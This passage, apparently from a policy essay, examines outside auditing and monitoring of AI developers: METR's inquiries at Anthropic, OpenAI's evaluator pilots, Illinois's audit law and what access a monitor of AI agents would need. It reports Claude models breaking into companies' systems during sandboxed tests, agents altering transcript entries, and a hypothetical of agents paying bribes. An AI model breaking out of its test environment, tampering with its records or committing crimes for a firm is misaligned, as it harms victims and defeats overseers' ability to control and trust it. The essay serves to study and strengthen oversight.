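METR is also investigating Anthropic's own hacking incidents under a separate agreement. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. It had found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions, but the review missed some sessions, which later revealed a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could help it find others that Anthropic missed. It can also question employees, whom Anthropic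 allows to share confidential information.

That agreement had an initial term of eight weeks, which would have ended in early November if it began when Anthropic announced it on 9 September. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report from the inquiry.

METR did publish a different investigation that day, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of test results (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration."

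So METR was able to contradict the company that had given it access, though readers could not see all of its reasons. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. A passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says they also removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. That is a much larger loss than any METR declared in its Frontier Risk Report.

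### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the fullest account of the terms and quotes OpenAI and the evaluators at length.

Some of the promised access is close to what METR proposed in July. METR will assess misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. It will sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), recorded attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could work against their developers undetected. Apollo will receive relevant training data and records of changes to the training.

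The other agreements are smaller. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the calculations inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Under the publication rules Apollo has described, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

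That last rule would seriously weaken a monitor. An informant is most useful when the company denies the informant's account and no document settles the matter. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim, but not what the claim was. Thompson's reports on Volkswagen went to prosecutors, so an employee's account could have an effect without becoming public.

OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the scope with each of them. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's general approach. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, assessors receive money or subsidized computing, and payment never depends on the result. Goodfire's independence is the most open to question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. By comparison, a corporate monitor may not take a job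 with the company for two years after the monitorship ends. As at Anthropic, the terms described so far set no penalty for a bad finding.

According to thezvi, the pilots fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. The three argue that the pilots' structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Justified or not, the firings may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

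The pilots could still lead to better access, and thezvi welcomes them as a first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, and METR has provisionally agreed to another study of OpenAI's monitoring.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, so no auditor has yet used the access that the law provides.

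Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of the developer's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor checks every year whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to meet them. The audit is therefore closer to a monitor's review of a compliance program than to an investigation of why an agent misbehaved.

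The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that this access is subject to reasonable security protocols.

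How much access auditors get will depend largely on how they and developers interpret "reasonably necessary." If a developer's framework promises that software reads all of its agents' transcripts, an auditor could argue for seeing a sample of the transcripts and the alerts. An ablation test would be harder to justify, because the audit is meant to check whether the developer kept its promises.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and both go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a technology distributor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must keep unredacted information for five years, so the redacted passages should still exist if the state asks for them.

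A bad audit could lead to a fine only if the attorney general acts. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Such companies might worry more about bad publicity. From 2027, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously injured. Officials would then learn of an incident much sooner than they could from an annual audit.

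### The White House Accord's external auditor

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. This one-page voluntary agreement also provides for outside auditors. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check this too (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

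The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The choice is therefore each company's. The quoted wording has no rules on payment, redactions or what the auditor may see. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the accord, even though Transluce's part lasts only six weeks.

Bad findings go to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. That could matter, because directors can overrule executives who would rather ignore a report. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding," and the signatories left open the possibility of its measures later becoming law.

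### Evidence in three places

These arrangements all concern companies that develop AI, so they would not cover a business like Luna's shop. According to the law firm FMG Law, the Illinois law applies to those who train frontier models. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy them. Andon Labs instead rents its models from other companies.

An evaluator inside the model provider might not be able to help either. Anthropic doesn't let even METR see customer data, and the records of a shop that runs on Claude would presumably count as customer data.

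Suppose a firm's AI agents have been paying bribes, and the firm settles with prosecutors and accepts a monitor. The firm has the agents' instructions, their stored notes, the payment records and the messages from its principals. The model provider has the model, its training history and perhaps written reasoning that the provider withholds from customers. The agents' software may run on the servers of a third company, the host, which has the server logs, backups and login records.

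The settlement would bind only the firm, so the monitor could not compel the AI provider to cooperate. Thompson could not compel Volkswagen's suppliers either, but he had access to the company's own engineers and files. In an AI-run firm, the provider may have the only copy of the model that made the decisions.

Delay makes this worse. Suppose the provider deletes the agents' reasoning after 30 days and retires the model after a year, while the host overwrites its server logs after 90 days. Prosecutors discover the bribes after six months and reach a settlement after two years. The reasoning and logs are gone before the investigation begins, and the model is retired during it, even though the provider and the host only followed their usual schedules. The monitor is left with payment records, instructions and any notes the agents did not erase.

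Prosecutors could ask the provider and host to preserve evidence as soon as they open a case, and they can subpoena existing records. But a subpoena for documents would not normally oblige a provider to keep a retired model running for a monitor to experiment on. A firm could prepare for this by requiring in its contracts that the provider keep each model version and the agents' reasoning for several years, and release them to a monitor at the firm's request. A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms, so a law or an industry standard might have to require them.

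The provider might also have a reason to resist. If a training fault caused the bribes, the evidence that clears the firm's managers could make the provider liable, so a monitor should not accept the provider's assurance that the model was working normally without checking it.

The table lists the main kinds of access a monitor would need. "Promised" means a company has agreed to give an outsider the access, but no published result shows it in use.

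| Access | Purpose | Who holds it | Has an outsider had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, stored where agents cannot change them | To establish what the agents did | The firm and its hosts; banks and suppliers have separate records | Partly. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, but agents had altered entries in some |
| Written reasoning | To look for motives and signs of concealment | The model provider; the firm may receive all, part or none of it | Yes. The Hugging Face investigators read it, and METR had it for GPT-5.6 Sol |
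| Saved model versions | To re-run decisions and test corrections | The provider, unless the firm runs its own copy | Partly. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the attack. OpenAI has promised METR and Apollo earlier checkpoints |
| Instructions and memory | To find out what the principals asked for and what the agents kept from earlier work | The firm, or a host that stores them | Partly, for the agents in the Hugging Face attack. No such access to an AI-run firm under investigation is known |
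| Training history | To find out whether training encouraged the misconduct | The provider | Promised to METR and Apollo at OpenAI, for selected models and runs |
| Authority to halt work | To stop harm while it is happening | The firm; the provider can cut off the model and the host can shut down the servers | No known case. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them at OpenAI |

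Outsiders have mostly been given access to material they can read afterwards, and they have had to get it from the AI developer's own staff. The gap between the access they have and what a monitor would need is largest in the last row.

### The companies' objections

#### Secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA. Information that is useful to competitors can also be important for assessing risk. For example, if a new training method makes a model more deceptive, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

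Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's November report on similar grounds. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

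This is a serious reason for keeping some findings from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping them from an investigator. A monitor of AI agents could report confidential material to prosecutors without publishing it, as human monitors do, and prosecutors could judge whether a redaction in the public version went too far. METR's reply also concerns how it handles secrets. In a February post, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality and said it limits who knows what, so that one careless employee could reveal less.

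#### Security

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In August, for example, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A thief who got hold of an unreleased model with its safeguards removed could do far more damage.

Companies can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on company machines, as Anthropic does, and by letting them run a model without copying it. But a company may be able to see what evaluators search for on its machines. That may be acceptable in a voluntary assessment, but a monitor would need at least a private place for notes and a private way to talk to informants, which is why METR's request for private interviews matters.

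#### Privacy

Transcripts may contain customers' medical questions, business plans or passwords. Customers did not agree to let an investigator read them, and a company might break its own contracts by handing them over.

In a pilot described in Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic gave groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR limited access to Claude conversations. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through a system that released only aggregate findings, so the researchers never saw a raw transcript. A monitor using this method could learn, for example, that 2 percent of an agent's purchases involved split orders, but would also need to know which orders were split and who approved them. The pilot also excluded business customers and people who connect their own software to Claude, and an AI-run firm would fall into one of these groups.

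A narrower exception would be more useful to a monitor. The firm could consent to the release of its own records, the provider could remove the personal details of people outside the firm, and the monitor could ask to see a name only when it mattered to a particular breach. Volkswagen's blacked-out documents show the risk that a company will use privacy as an excuse, so someone other than the company should settle disputes about what to remove.

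#### Cost

Reuters described a dispute about trade secrets, but expense will also limit what outsiders can do. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some things unread. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners, with decades of established procedure.

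METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford a larger team than most nonprofits. However, it cannot cover every developer, and donations are an uncertain way to fund permanent supervision. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that someone else distributes, which would also stop them from rewarding a lenient evaluator.

For a small AI-run firm, the difficulty is cost. The computing for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost about $400,000, four times the budget that Andon Labs gave Luna to open a shop. But a shop produces far fewer records. If Luna makes 50 decisions a day and each takes a person five minutes to check, checking a month's decisions takes 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. A monitor could read a sample of them for a modest fee. Replay would cost more, so prosecutors might reserve it for cases where the records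 leave an important question unanswered.
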